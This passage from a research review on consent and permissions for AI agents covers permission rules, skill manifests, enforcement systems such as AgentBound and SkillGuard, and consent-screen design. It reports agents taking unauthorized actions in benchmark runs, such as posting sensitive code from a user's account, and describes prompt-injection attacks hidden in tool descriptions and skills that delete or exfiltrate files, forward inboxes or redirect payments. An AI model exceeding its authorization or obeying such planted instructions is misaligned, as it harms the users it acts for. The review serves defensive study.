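Standing rules pose a similar problem, because a user may not realise how much she has allowed. The best evidence comes from Claude Code's settings files. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one rule allowing commands to run without a prompt. Five percent allowed any command, and another 43% had a rule such as "Bash(python:*)", which allows any command that begins with "python".

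In practice, that rule permits almost anything, though it looks as if it covers one program. Python is a programming language, so a command that starts with "python" can include instructions to delete a folder, read saved passwords or send files to a stranger. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those who wrote rules. If they are shares of all active users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule had allowed this much, but if they are shares of rule-writers, about half had.

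Programmers may write such rules because they misunderstand them or because they think the convenience is worth the risk. Some surely misunderstand them, but programmers are more likely than most people to know what Python can do. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks entirely, so plenty of users are willing to go without them. To tell the two explanations apart, someone would have to ask programmers what their own rules allow.

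Either way, a rule like this removes the prompts that might have revealed the mistake. Reusing a good decision is valuable, but a careless rule can do more harm than carelessly approving one command, because the rule applies to every later command that fits it.

The product often decides how broad a rule will be. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven programming agents and related systems, describes what happens when a user of one of them, OpenCode, clicks "always allow". OpenCode looks up the command in a list of about 130 entries, written by a language model, that sets how many words of the command the rule should keep. If the user approves a "git commit" command, which saves her work, the rule covers all later "git commit" commands but not other git commands. This is a sensible compromise, but the user doesn't set the rule's limits herself.

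Anthropic's Claude Code disregards some advance decisions in auto mode. Very broad permission rules don't apply in that mode, because they would let commands skip the automated check. They take effect again when the user switches to another mode.

### Checking partway through

Besides deciding everything beforehand or approving every step, people can have an agent stop at a few chosen points. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) worked out where those points should be to finish a task correctly in the least time.

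Researchers first watched eight people use existing agents. Seven disliked seeing the result only at the end, but checking every step was no better. One said they would rather do the job without an agent than check every step. When something went wrong, people usually noticed it in the result, went back through the steps to find the first mistake, told the agent how to fix it and waited while it redid the rest.

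The researchers' model compares the time it takes to stop for a check with the time this repair takes. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, its chance of completing k steps without a mistake is p^k. At 87.5% per step, an eight-step task has about a 34% chance of finishing without an error. Leaving more steps between checks makes a mistake more likely and gives the user more steps to search and the agent more to redo, but each check takes time even if nothing is wrong. The model works backwards from the end of the task to find the set of checks with the lowest expected total time.

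In the main experiment, 48 people supervised a simulated agent that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person did every kind of task twice, once with checks at the points the model chose and once with a single check at the end. The intermediate checks cut the average time by 13.5%, from 265 seconds to 229, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them.

The benefit of intermediate checks depended on when the agent went wrong. They cut task time by about 29% when the mistake came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but made the task 4.5% slower when it came late. Each check was also 38% quicker because people had only the latest few steps to think about.

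Participants in this study looked for errors in a task they wanted done, and didn't have to decide whether the agent should be allowed to do something. Zhou and colleagues also compared the checks only with a check at the end, so the 13.5% doesn't show that a few checks work better than an approved plan or a prompt at every step.

Participants wanted more checks on tasks they thought important or difficult, such as planning a trip, and fewer on simple ones, such as filling a shopping cart. But the agent often failed at shopping. A user who set rules in advance on that basis would have left out some of the checks she needed most, which a schedule based on the agent's track record would have included.

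Actions that can't be undone need to be checked beforehand. If an agent emails the wrong person at step three, a check at step four is too late. Zhou and colleagues suggest mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent seems. A check before the action is again an "ask" rule, so it will protect users only if they are more willing to refuse than the people who wrote rules in Yan's study.

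## Can a summary written in advance describe what an agent will do?

A summary written in advance can accurately describe what an agent is able to do if software enforces the limits it states. Predicting what the agent will choose to do within those limits is much harder. Few summaries today describe even what the agent is able to do. In a recent sample of skills, about seven in eight didn't list any tools.

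If a summary is wrong, the user will be misinformed however carefully she reads it.

### A harmless script with broad instructions

In *An Experience Report on Teaching Students to Evaluate AI Agent Skills*, Wen, Chinn and Bai (2026) describe three skills they built for students to inspect in two cybersecurity courses. One skill's stated purpose is to reduce confirmations during routine maintenance of a software project, such as formatting code and light cleanup. It consists of a short script and a page of instructions for the agent.

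The script only checks which common maintenance files exist and prints a suggested workflow. Someone who reviewed only the code would find nothing objectionable.

The risk lies in the instructions. When the user asks for formatting or light cleanup, the agent must treat "related follow-up actions" as already approved and ask only if an action is "obviously unrelated" to the maintenance. A setting in the same file also lets the skill act without asking for consent each time.

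Suppose the user asks the agent for a light cleanup. It deletes some temporary files, as she wanted, and then a folder of old test results, since old results are a kind of clutter. Next it removes a half-finished feature that nobody has touched for months. None of these steps is obviously unrelated to cleaning up, so she never sees a prompt, and the agent has followed its instructions throughout.

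A summary of this skill might read "Formats code and tidies up without asking each time". That would be true, but she couldn't tell from it whether her test results were safe. Wen and colleagues suggest changing the skill to list every action the agent may take without asking. She could check that list against what she wants, which she can't do with the word "related".

Some evidence suggests that explicit rules help agents too. In *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), three models scored between 97.3% and 100% on cases where a written policy settled the right decision. Vaguer instructions are difficult even for people. Three computer-science students read 156 short scenarios and decided whether the agent should act, ask permission, ask for missing information or refuse. All three agreed on only 79. Nobody can write a summary that settles what an instruction allows if people can't agree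 on what it allows.

The students in the skills course had already learned to review code and reason about access control, but Wen and colleagues observed that they still needed guidance to look beyond the script to what they would be authorising. This was an impression from two small classes, and they did not measure it, but most people who install skills know less about security than these students did.

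### How often do agents go beyond their instructions?

A script does the same thing every time it runs on the same input, but an agent may not. In another example from Wen and colleagues, a script lists files that nobody has updated for a year, and the agent has instructions to remove any that look unused. Which files it removes depends on how it judges "unused" each time.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, measured how often agents exceed what they were asked to do. They collected 44 documented cases of agents overstepping and expanded them into 286 tasks. For each task, they specified the user's request, what would count as completing it, and at least one action that the request didn't authorise. In one task, the user wanted help with a programming error and allowed the agent to consult a forum. The agent found the fix, but it also used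 the user's account to post a reply containing sensitive code.

Four models attempted every task at two levels of reasoning effort, in three programs for running agents. Agents took an unauthorised action in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs, with rates from 10.5% to 26.6% across combinations of model, effort and program. More reasoning made no overall difference to the rate. The researchers deliberately left the unauthorised actions technically possible, so the result shows what agents do when the only limit on them is the request.

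Agents probably exceed their authority less often on ordinary errands than the one task in five that Zhang and colleagues say users can expect. The researchers built their tasks from known failures and put a source of pressure into each, such as a vague request, an outdated instruction or a standing setting that conflicted with the new request. However, they counted only the unauthorised actions they had listed for each task, so they may have missed others. In matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than when someone had planted malicious instructions (17.6%).

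The researchers also ran 30 of the tasks three times with each of the 24 combinations. The agent overstepped at least once in 24.3% of these 720 sets of three runs. If each run had an independent 19.2% chance of overstepping, the figure would have been about 47%. Most overreach therefore seems to recur when the same agent repeats the same task, so a developer could find much of it by testing.

A skill's author, however, doesn't know which agent will load the skill, and a summary based on tests of one agent may not hold for another. The model GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, overstepped in about 14% of runs in two of the programs and 19% in the third.

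Asking a model how it would behave isn't a reliable substitute for testing it. Pochampally showed ten models a proposed action and recorded how often they answered that they would check with the user. When the same models had to carry out the tasks with simulated tools, all ten checked less often. For one model, the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. Some of the gap may exist because the models chose their own actions in the second test and may have picked ones that needed no approval.

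In the study by Zhang and colleagues, agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that didn't. But the user was another AI model instructed to refuse anything unauthorised, and Yan's experiment showed that real people are more lenient. Agents also tended to ask late. In 214 of the 313 runs in which an agent both overstepped and contacted the user, it made contact only after its first unauthorised action.

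Complaints from users suggest that these failures also happen outside the laboratory. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) sorts users' reports of failed delegations and counts 498 (7.5%) in which the agent went outside the task and 276 (4.2%) in which it took a consequential or hard-to-reverse step without asking. Only 81 reports were about agents that asked unnecessarily. These percentages are shares of complaints, not of tasks, and people may be more likely to report a lost file than an unnecessary question.

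### Permission that outlasts the task

An installed skill stays in effect until the user removes it, whereas an ordinary request expires when the agent has dealt with it. Installing a skill therefore authorises tasks the user hasn't thought of yet. The maintenance skill approves related actions only "for the current task", but it does so again for every later maintenance task.

The instructions she agreed to can also change. Another classroom skill saves assignment reminders by adding them to its own instruction file. The agent reads that file in later sessions, so a sentence copied from an assignment sheet in March can become an instruction in April. Any summary of the file could be out of date after the skill's first use. Saving the reminders in a separate file would avoid this.

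Most skills that rely on outside software have a similar weakness. In *Beyond Maliciousness*, Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) examined 6,309 skills from two online marketplaces and found 2,871 that depended on other software. All but 41 of these left the version of at least one component open, so the component's developer can change what the skill does without the skill's author or user doing anything.

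### How much do skills declare?

Pandey and colleagues also compared what skills could do with what their authors had declared. They had an AI model read every file in each skill and infer what the skill could do. The model found evidence that half of the skills could run commands on the user's computer, 31% could send data over the network, and 13% could reach passwords or other credentials.

The standard format for skills has an optional field in which the author can list tools. Of the 6,061 skills whose headers the researchers could read, 770 (12.7%) had anything in it. These lists were often wrong:

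| How the list compared with the skill's files | Skills | Share of the 770 |
|---|---|---|
| Matched | 166 | 22% |
| Only left out capabilities | 300 | 39% |
| Only included unnecessary capabilities | 147 | 19% |
| Did both | 157 | 20% |

Fewer than 3% of the 6,061 skills therefore had a list that matched their capabilities. Some of the others had little to declare, since about three in ten skills in the full sample contained only advice or other material with no significant capability. But 59% of the existing lists left something out, most often the ability to run commands or use the network. The format has no way to list access to credentials.

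Users could easily misread even an accurate list as a limit on which tools the agent can use. Listing a tool pre-approves it, so the agent can use it without a prompt, but the agent can still use unlisted tools. A short list therefore means more prompts and doesn't make the skill less powerful.

Skill authors may leave things out of their declarations because a skill works just as well if they declare nothing. Android developers, by contrast, tended to request more permissions than their apps needed, because the phone would block anything they hadn't requested.

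The exact figures may be unreliable. Three of the five authors work for Metano Labs, which makes the scanner used in the study, and nobody outside the company has evaluated it. The scanner inferred capabilities from files. Only about one skill in twelve ran a command during its single test session, although one session exercises little of what a skill can do. On one marketplace, 88% of the lists left something out, compared with 31% on the other. But the low number of declarations doesn't depend on the scanner, since the researchers only had to check whether the field was empty.

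### From a manifest to an enforced limit

Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026), in *AgentBound*, adapted Android's permission system to MCP servers, the programs that supply agents with tools. Their example is an agent that writes documentation for a software project, using one server to handle files and another to fetch web pages. The process has four steps:

1. Declaration. Each server's developer writes a manifest with a short description in English and a list of capabilities from a fixed vocabulary. The file server needs to read and write files, and the web server needs outgoing network access.
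2. Narrowing. Before the servers start, the agent has to turn these general capabilities into specific permissions, such as reading one project folder, writing to one README file and visiting one documentation site.
3. Approval. The user sees the specific permissions and agrees to them. If the folder changes from one run to the next, she has to approve it again.
4. Enforcement. Each server runs in a container, an isolated environment that starts with access to nothing. AgentBound opens only the folders and web addresses she approved, and it stops the run if the agent requests a capability that isn't in the manifest.

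Suppose an attacker hides an instruction in a tool's description for the agent to erase every file it reads and send the contents to the attacker's website. The model may try to follow the instruction, but both actions will fail because the project folder is read-only and the attacker's site isn't on the approved list.

Few developers have written manifests for their servers, so the researchers used AI models to generate manifests from the code of 296 popular servers. They asked the developers of 96 servers to check the results. Seventeen accepted the manifest, four rejected it, four were still discussing it, and 71 never replied. The reported accuracy of 80.9% is based only on the 21 developers who accepted or rejected the manifest. Even if those developers were typical, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 92%.

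Two of the researchers also wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers, and 96.4% of the individual entries matched the generated ones. This figure is less impressive than it sounds because a typical server needs only three or four of the 17 capabilities compared, so a blank manifest would already match about four-fifths of the entries. Only 28 of the 48 generated manifests were completely right, and most of the mistakes were omissions. An omission in AgentBound may stop a tool from working, but unlike an omission in a skill, it can't give the tool hidden access.

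Bühler and colleagues didn't test whether users understood the approval dialog. A single tester gave consent throughout the security experiments.

### The same idea applied to skills

Pan, Sun and colleagues (2026) designed *SkillGuard* to control skills as well as servers. Its manifest marks each capability as "allow", "confirm" or "deny", and can restrict it further, for example to files in the current project. Whenever the agent tries to use a tool, SkillGuard identifies the capability the action needs and checks the manifest, the default rules and the user's earlier approvals before letting the action run. If the action needs confirmation, the user can allow it once, allow it for the session or deny it. Allowing it for the session doesn't lift any restrictions in the manifest.

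Commands need an extra check, because a single command can start a script that does almost anything. A second AI model reads the command and any script it refers to, then lists the capabilities they need. In one test, an attacker had added a "backup" step to a skill for editing Word documents. The backup script would have uploaded the user's document to the attacker's server. SkillGuard blocked it because the manifest didn't allow the skill to post anything to the web.

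Pan and colleagues report that their vocabulary covers 99.93% of the instructions they examined, but this figure doesn't measure the accuracy of any manifest. They searched 1,260 real skills for instructions to act on a particular resource, such as a file or a web page, and 1,407 of the 1,408 examples fitted a category they had already defined. Another 476 skills contained no explicit instruction of this kind and didn't count towards the figure.

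The tests of SkillGuard used 50 skills and three agents. When attackers blended malicious instructions into a skill's normal workflow, SkillGuard cut their success rate from 35.3% to 20.7%. When the instructions were obvious, the rate fell from 36.7% to 18.0%. The agents also completed fewer legitimate tasks with SkillGuard, 80.6% instead of 87.1%. All of that loss came from one agent, Codex, which fell from 97.6% to 78.0%.

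The manifests in these tests were unusually good because two of the researchers wrote them by hand after studying safe versions of the skills. No users took part, and the system automatically approved every request for a permission in the manifest. Pan and colleagues point out that real users might have refused some of those requests and stopped more attacks, but the experiments on per-action prompts give little reason to expect a large improvement.

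### Translating tools into plain words

Both systems use technical categories, which somebody has to translate into terms an ordinary user would recognise, such as spending money or deleting something. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* includes a test of whether an AI model can do this.

Three people labelled 120 tools according to what each could do, using only its name, description and list of inputs. Yan used 20 of these tools to refine the model's instructions and the other 100 to test it. The model chose exactly the same set of labels as the people for 69.0% of the test tools, and agreed with them on the main action for 90.0%. Yan deliberately included ambiguous and high-stakes tools, so the model might do better on a typical collection. But the test didn't include misleading descriptions, which an attacker would have reason to write.

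Yan then simulated a user who set a "never" rule for each kind of action. The rules missed 14% of the tools they should have blocked and wrongly blocked 4% of the others. Referring uncertain cases to the user reduced the misses to 11% but caused more unnecessary interruptions. The misses didn't fall further because the model made most of its mistakes with high confidence.

The model also labelled ten difficult tools ten times each, and the action labels for five of them changed between runs. Saving the first answer would make the rule consistent, but that answer might still be wrong. Yan concludes that the labelling isn't reliable enough to serve as a security boundary on its own.

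### A description and a limit

"The agent will only send messages about your trip" is a prediction that may be right on most runs but wrong on an important one. "The agent can email only the hotel and the airline" can be true on every run if the mail software refuses all other addresses. The user can then rely on that statement without knowing anything about the agent's judgement.

Enforced limits are much coarser than most people's wishes, though. In one attack that got past SkillGuard, a skill for handling email forwarded the whole inbox to an outsider, using the same permissions it needed to send ordinary messages. In another, the agent replaced politically sensitive words in a document it had permission to edit. In an attack on AgentBound, the description of a tool for telling the time contained instructions for the agent to redirect cryptocurrency payments. AgentBound couldn't stop it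 because the payments went through a service the agent was allowed to use.

Narrower permissions would prevent some of these problems. For example, a list of approved recipients would have stopped the inbox leak. But a list of files or addresses permits bad edits as well as good ones, so the user still has to check the document or trust the agent.

Some rules are also weaker than they sound. If an AI model classifies which tools count as deleting, the rule "Never delete anything" is only as reliable as the model's labels. A summary that presents the rule as a guarantee would mislead even a user who understood it fully.

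## Which designs help people notice or understand a summary?

Researchers have found several designs that make people look more closely or choose more safely, but very few that reliably help them understand what they are agreeing to. The best-known example is a browser warning that nearly doubled the share of people who heeded it, although people understood it little better than the old one.

### Steering people without informing them

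*Improving SSL Warnings* (2015) describes a Google team's attempt to write a better certificate warning for Chrome, whose users were clicking through most of the ones they saw. According to eWeek's *Google Study Shows Users Fail to Understand Security Warnings*, an ideal warning would tell people where the threat came from, what data was at risk and whether it might be a false alarm.

The team removed every technical term from the main text and lowered its reading level from age 16 to age 11. They also left things out to keep the text short. According to SecurityWeek, they reasoned that getting some of the message across was better than getting none of it across.

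Understanding barely improved. Sophos' *Google redesigns security warnings after 70% of Chrome users ignore them* quotes the team calling the result disappointing and saying comprehension was lower than they wanted for every text they tried.

What worked was the layout. The new warning had a prominent "Back to safety" button, and the link to continue was hidden behind another button marked "Advanced". Google calls this opinionated design, because the screen makes one choice look better than the other. The team compared three warnings in a field experiment, with figures from Felt's slides and Help Net Security's *Browser security warning redesigned with partial success*:

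| Warning | Turned back | Sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Old warning | 30.9% | 4,551 |
| Unsuccessful redesign | 32.1% | 4,075 |
| Final redesign | 58.3% | 4,644 |

The unsuccessful redesign beat the old warning by 1.2 points, which could easily be due to chance. The final redesign beat the old warning by 27 points, and the effect persisted when Google released the new design to everyone.

Opinionated design, which steers users toward one choice, suits browser warnings because turning back is nearly always safer. But the designer of a permission summary doesn't know whether a particular user wants her agent to delete email. The company also usually wants her to agree, and opinionated design works for that too, as it did in cookie notices with no reject button on the first page.

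A more honest use would be to steer people towards the narrowest permission that is enough for the task. If "Drafts only" is the big button and "Send without asking" takes an extra click, someone who doesn't read the screen risks less. This makes the broader permission harder to grant for people who need it, and Google's team worried that some users wouldn't notice the "Advanced" button.

### Making people look at the key text

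*Your Attention Please* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2013) tested "attractors", changes to a dialog that draw the eye to its most important line. Some were purely visual. Others temporarily blocked the risky button, for example until the user moved the mouse across the key text or typed it out.

In two of three experiments, participants doing a task on what looked like another company's website were asked to install a browser plugin. The installation dialog contained clues that the software might be harmful. People whose dialog temporarily blocked the install button were significantly less likely to ignore those clues than those who saw an ordinary dialog.

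The other experiment tested whether people noticed a critical new message in a familiar dialog. Before the message changed, the attractor had pointed at unimportant text. People with a blocking attractor were two to three times as likely to make an informed decision as people without one.

Tripling the share of people who notice a change is one of the larger effects of any design on people who have stopped looking. But if about 14% notice a change in an ordinary dialog, more than half would still miss it after that increase. *Harder to Ignore?*, a follow-up by the same team, calls the study "an artificial experiment", and participants had less reason to care about the dialog than they would on their own computer.

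Blocking attractors, which stop people from continuing until they interact with the key line, improved decisions because that line made sense once people had read it. They would probably also help when an agent asks to email a file to an unfamiliar address. Forcing someone to type out "mail.modify" would annoy her without helping her decide, because the term doesn't tell her what she is allowing.

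The delay also applies to every request, including harmless ones, so it makes sense only for rare, serious requests. Varying a request's appearance takes the user no extra time, and it kept the students who used Vance and Jenkins's app store more careful for three weeks.

### Simpler words

Simplifying privacy notices had little or no effect on how well people understood them in an experiment by two law professors, Omri Ben-Shahar and Adam Chilton (*Simplification of Privacy Disclosures*, 2016). They asked people for very sensitive personal information and varied the accompanying privacy notice, using techniques that experts recommend for making notices clearer. Simplification also had little or no effect on how much people were willing to reveal or what rights they thought they had.

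This is strong evidence against relying on plain language, because the experiment measured both understanding and behaviour, and its questions were personal enough that people had reason to care about the answers.

Most people may not have read either version, in which case the experiment shows little about how clear wording affects those who do read. That doesn't help designers of permission summaries, whose users don't read much either. A failure to read also can't explain the Chrome result, because that warning filled the whole page and simpler wording still didn't make it well understood.

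Privacy notices and certificate warnings describe things most people never see, such as data sharing between companies or an attacker on the network. An agent's permission summary can describe something familiar, such as deleting your email. Plain wording might therefore help more in an agent's summary than it did in a privacy notice, but designers shouldn't count on this until someone has tested it.

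### Standard labels

A standard label puts the same facts in the same place every time, like a nutrition label. Kelley and colleagues designed one for privacy, a table with kinds of information down the side and uses across the top. In *Standardizing Privacy Notices* (2010), they compared standard formats with ordinary privacy policies in an online study of 764 people. People using the standard formats found information faster and more accurately, and disliked the experience less.

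That is a real gain in comprehension, but the participants looked things up because the researchers asked them to. The study shows that a label is a good reference for someone with a question, but not that a person in a hurry to install an app will have a question to look up.

Where the label appears also seems to matter. Kelley, Cranor and Sadeh (2013), in *Privacy as Part of the App Decision-Making Process*, put a short list of "Privacy Facts" on the page where people were still comparing apps. The old Android screen showed permissions only after the user had chosen an app. In a laboratory study of 20 people and an online experiment with 366, the earlier label helped people choose apps that requested fewer permissions. The equivalent for agents would be to show a skill's permissions in the marketplace, next to those of competing skills.

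Since late 2020, Apple has required developers to provide self-reported privacy labels for their apps in the App Store. Zhang and colleagues (2022) interviewed 24 iPhone users for *How Usable Are iOS App Privacy Labels?* and found that the labels' structure confused people and some of the terms were unfamiliar. The labels also weren't linked to the phone's permission settings, so users who disliked what they read had no obvious way to act on it.

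*Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows* (Ma, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) reviews later studies of such labels. It concludes that a structured label can change how risky an app seems and how willing people are to go ahead, but that people struggle when the terms are unfamiliar or the label doesn't match what the app does. Few skills have an accurate list of tools, so a standard label for skills would have the same mismatch from the start.

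### Giving a reason

Developers can also explain why an app requests a permission. In a survey of 772 smartphone users, Tan and colleagues (2014) found that people were significantly more likely to approve requests that came with an explanation. Cao and colleagues saw the same pattern on real phones.

Both studies measured approval. Neither shows that the people who read an explanation understood the request better.

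An agent can write a convincing reason for any action, including one requested in a malicious email. A stated purpose is safer if the user can check it against the task she gave the agent.

### Slowing people down and testing them

In the most detailed recent experiment on consent screens, Ma and colleagues asked 293 American parents of young children to imagine that their child wanted to use a learning app called KidsZone. Each parent saw the app's privacy policy in one of six designs, took a six-question quiz without being able to look back at the policy, and decided whether to consent. Parents needed at least five correct answers to pass. They thought they were giving feedback on the app.

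Everyone had to scroll through the same full policy, and the designs differed in what the researchers added to it:

| Design | Passed first time | Median time on the policy | Called the process a burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 17.4% | 10 seconds | 17.4% |
| Key passages highlighted | 19.1% | 8 seconds | 19.1% |
| Highlights and short explanations | 20.8% | 39 seconds | 40.8% |
| Highlights, split into six timed pages | 30.6% | 55 seconds | 24.5% |
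| Highlights and explanations, split into six timed pages | 14.5% | 51 seconds | 43.6% |
| Plain text, then seven timed slides | 41.7% | 70 seconds | 31.2% |

Each timed page or slide stayed on screen for at least five seconds. The policy is more than 1,000 words long and would take four or five minutes to read properly, so a parent who spent ten seconds on it had mostly scrolled. Highlighting every passage needed for the quiz made almost no difference.

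The slides had the highest pass rate, but they didn't reliably beat plain text after Ma and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons. The only two designs whose pass rates differed reliably were the slides and the timed pages with explanations. Average scores ranged from 52% to 63% and didn't differ reliably. With about fifty parents per design, the study could easily have missed a real benefit, and a rise in the pass rate from 17% to 42% would be worthwhile.

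If the slides helped, it isn't clear why. Parents who viewed them saw the key terms twice, in simpler language, with pictures and a delay. Each slide also asked and answered a question about one term, which is good preparation for a quiz on the same terms.

Adding explanations to the timed pages didn't help. Parents who saw the explanations spent about as long on the policy as those who didn't, so they had more to read in about the same time.

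The slides added less time overall than the table suggests. They added a minute of reading, but parents who had seen them finished the quiz 35 seconds faster. The median total was 152 seconds with the slides, 122 with plain text, and 162 with the highlighted policy split into timed pages.

### A second chance at the quiz

In the three designs with explanations or slides, parents who failed the quiz learned which questions they had got wrong, reviewed the material and took the same quiz again. Of the 113 who did this, 66.4% improved their score. The timed pages with explanations had the highest pass rate on the second attempt, at 34% of retakers, but that design's retake typically added well over two minutes.

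Parents may have improved partly by ruling out answers they now knew were wrong. Most questions had four options, so guessing among the other three would correct about a third of the mistakes. Retakers corrected between 45% and 52%, so they had probably learned something too. But most of them got the hardest question, about settling disputes outside court, wrong both times.

Despite the improvement, only 67 of the 151 parents in these three designs reached the threshold, counting both attempts. The other 84 couldn't consent. A real app with this rule would have turned away more than half of its customers, whatever the legal case for requiring proof of understanding.

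In the other three designs, parents could consent whatever their score, and knowing what the policy said made no visible difference to their decision. Of the 110 who failed, 107 consented (97.3%), as did 31 of the 32 who passed.

Not all 107 necessarily made a mistake. The policy was fairly ordinary, the decision was hypothetical, and a parent might sensibly accept the policy without knowing how the company settles disputes. But the result does show that an "I agree" click gives almost no information about whether the person understood. Asking parents whether they understood the terms wasn't much more informative, since 85% of the answers were positive.

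The burden figures may be too low. Of 1,207 people who started the study, 914 didn't finish. Most left near the beginning, but some who left later may have been those who minded the delays most.

A five-second delay and a short quiz might be reasonable before someone connects an agent to a bank account, but they would be intolerable before each of ten tasks a day, and people would soon memorize the answers.

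### Describing consequences

Agent designers have proposed replacing technical permissions with consequences anyone can recognise, such as spending money or deleting something. Yan's experiment used plain descriptions like these, but all three groups saw the same ones, so it can't show whether the descriptions helped.

Programmers would like summaries to cover more than the type of action. Salerno and colleagues conclude that users also care whether an action matches what they wanted, whether they can undo it, and whether they can work out afterwards what happened. These are stated preferences, and people don't always use the information they ask for.

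*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* recommends that a settings page make clear what each rule decides now and what it leaves for later. For example, "Ask me before deleting" sounds like protection, but describing the same rule as "You will have to decide about each deletion yourself" might persuade more people to choose "never". That effect is a reasonable guess, since nobody in the experiment saw wording like that.

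### Narrower choices than yes or no

When an agent asks to email a brochure to a customer, an ordinary dialog offers "Allow" and "Always allow". Choosing "Always allow" lets the agent send any attachment to any recipient from then on. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) introduces ConLeash, a system that offers options in between, such as always allowing files from one folder to go to one recipient.

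ConLeash describes each action by what it does, where its data comes from and goes, and how sensitive that data is. It prompts the user again only when a new action goes outside the limits she has already approved. For example, a user who lets the agent search the sales folder isn't prompted for further searches there, but she is if the agent starts searching her whole home directory.

Li and colleagues tested ConLeash on 16 people, who each used it for three tasks and an ordinary dialog for three others. The agent's actions were prerecorded, and in four of the six tasks the agent went beyond what the user had asked for. People chose a limited form of "Always allow" in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash, and the unlimited form in 13.3% of their decisions with the ordinary dialog. Fifteen of the 16 preferred ConLeash, and the other had no preference.

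People who were offered ConLeash's narrower versions of "Always allow" used them, and the lasting permissions they granted were safer than a blanket "Always allow". But many users of the ordinary dialog clicked "Allow" for one action at a time, which is narrower still if they read each request. ConLeash also offered several versions of "Always allow" where the ordinary dialog had one, so even people clicking at random would have chosen some version of it more often.

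Participants gave ConLeash a median of five out of five for "I understood what I was authorizing", compared with four for the ordinary dialog. They took no quiz, so we don't know whether they understood their choices. Li and colleagues also don't report how many unwanted actions people blocked with each dialog. One of the researchers moderated every session, which may have made participants more careful or more polite.

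Participants could also type their own rules for three tasks with a live agent. ConLeash enforced 45 of the 48 rules. The other three were too vague for it to interpret, such as "don't touch my photos". Most people would think that rule was clear, so a product that can't enforce it needs to tell the user before the agent starts.

In a different test, which simulated consent instead of asking people, ConLeash made the right decision on 98.2% of steps in 984 scripted cases. This shows that the software can keep an agent within the limits someone has chosen, but not whether real users would choose good limits.

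### Testing designs on simulated users

*Janus* (Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) compared six ways of involving users in an agent's permissions, each in three scenarios with three kinds of simulated user. User input could greatly improve privacy and security, and help from an AI model could reduce the effort of deciding. No design was best in every case, and the results depended on allowing for permission fatigue.

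Simulations are useful for finding designs that would fail even with an ideal user. They can't show whether a real person would notice or understand a line of text, and they model fatigue only in the way their designers chose.

Brigham and colleagues give an example of a decision that needs the user. Someone emails an agent asking for the details of a family reunion. The sender may be a cousin or a stranger, and often only the user can tell.

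A rule such as "Answer questions from my family" can look fine until the user considers a particular email it would apply to. Trying a new rule on a few awkward cases before saving it could reveal problems that are hard to see from the wording alone. There is little evidence from studies with people, and it isn't very encouraging, because Yan's participants often wrote rules that didn't match their own answers to the examples. An interface that pointed out these mismatches might work better.

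### A summary for an inbox agent

Here is the sort of summary that an agent for sorting email might show today:

> Inbox Helper wants access to your account.
>
> Manage your email. Access your contacts. Act on your behalf.
>
> Buttons: "Allow" (large and coloured), "Cancel"

A better version might look like this:

A permission summary for an email agent could read: "Inbox Helper will sort your email until Friday. It can read every message in your inbox. It will archive newsletters without asking. You can move them back. It can write replies, but it can't send them. It can't delete anything." The summary would have three buttons: a large, coloured one labelled "Drafts only", and two others labelled "Let it send to people I choose" and "Don't allow".

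The evidence for these changes is uneven:

| Change | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The narrowest useful permission has the prominent button | Good evidence from Chrome that this changes behaviour, but not understanding |
| The user can choose between limits | Li and colleagues' 16 participants used such options and felt better informed, but nobody tested their understanding |
| "Read every message" replaces "Manage your email" | Android users misread broad headings, but simpler wording did little for privacy notices or browser warnings |
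| The summary lists what the agent can't do | Android users couldn't tell what a list left out, but adding this is untested |
| The summary says that archiving is reversible | Programmers told Salerno and colleagues that they care about this, but its effect is untested |
| The permission ends on Friday | Phone users wanted a quarter of their grants to be temporary, which is a preference only |

The lines about sending and deleting belong in the summary only if software enforces them. With Gmail's combined scope, the product would have to block the sending tool itself.

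If the user picks "Let it send to people I choose", the next screen could keep the button disabled until she selects those people by name. Like the blocking dialogs that Bravo-Lillo and colleagues tested, this would make her deal with the most important detail before going on. The software could also enforce her list of recipients.

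## How can understanding of a delegation be measured?

The most informative test is to plant actions that exceed the permissions people granted, then measure how often people catch them and how often they wrongly flag permitted actions. But someone who lets a planted action through may have failed to notice or understand it, or been unwilling to refuse it, so researchers also need a separate measure of understanding.

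Medical researchers have worked on this for decades, because they need informed consent from volunteers. Their results depend a lot on the method. In a South African study described in aidsmap's *HIV vaccine trials*, Lindegger and co-authors (2006) assessed 59 people, most of them potential volunteers for vaccine trials, on seven topics such as placebos and the right to withdraw. They judged the same people in four ways:

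| Method | Understanding "good enough" |
|---|---|
| Participants rated their own understanding | 86% |
| Participants marked statements true or false | 82% |
| Participants explained the trial as if to a friend | 69% |
| Participants said what should happen in an invented situation | 67% |

The researchers chose the passing standard for each method, so part of the gap may come from those choices. But the easier tests did miss serious mistakes. One person passed the true-or-false questions on placebos, then said that both the placebo and the vaccine protect people. Someone who joined a trial believing that might take more risks with HIV.

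### Time on screen and eye movements

Time on screen can show that someone didn't read a summary, but it can't show that they did. *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms* (Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues, 2026) puts average reading speed at 238 words a minute, so a 60-word summary should take about 15 seconds. A user who clicks "Allow" after two seconds can't have read it all. A user who takes 15 seconds may have read every word, or may have looked away to answer a text message.

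Ma and colleagues made people scroll to the end of their privacy policy, but they point out that this shows exposure to the text, not reading. In the same study, explanations kept parents on the highlighted policy for longer but barely raised the pass rate.

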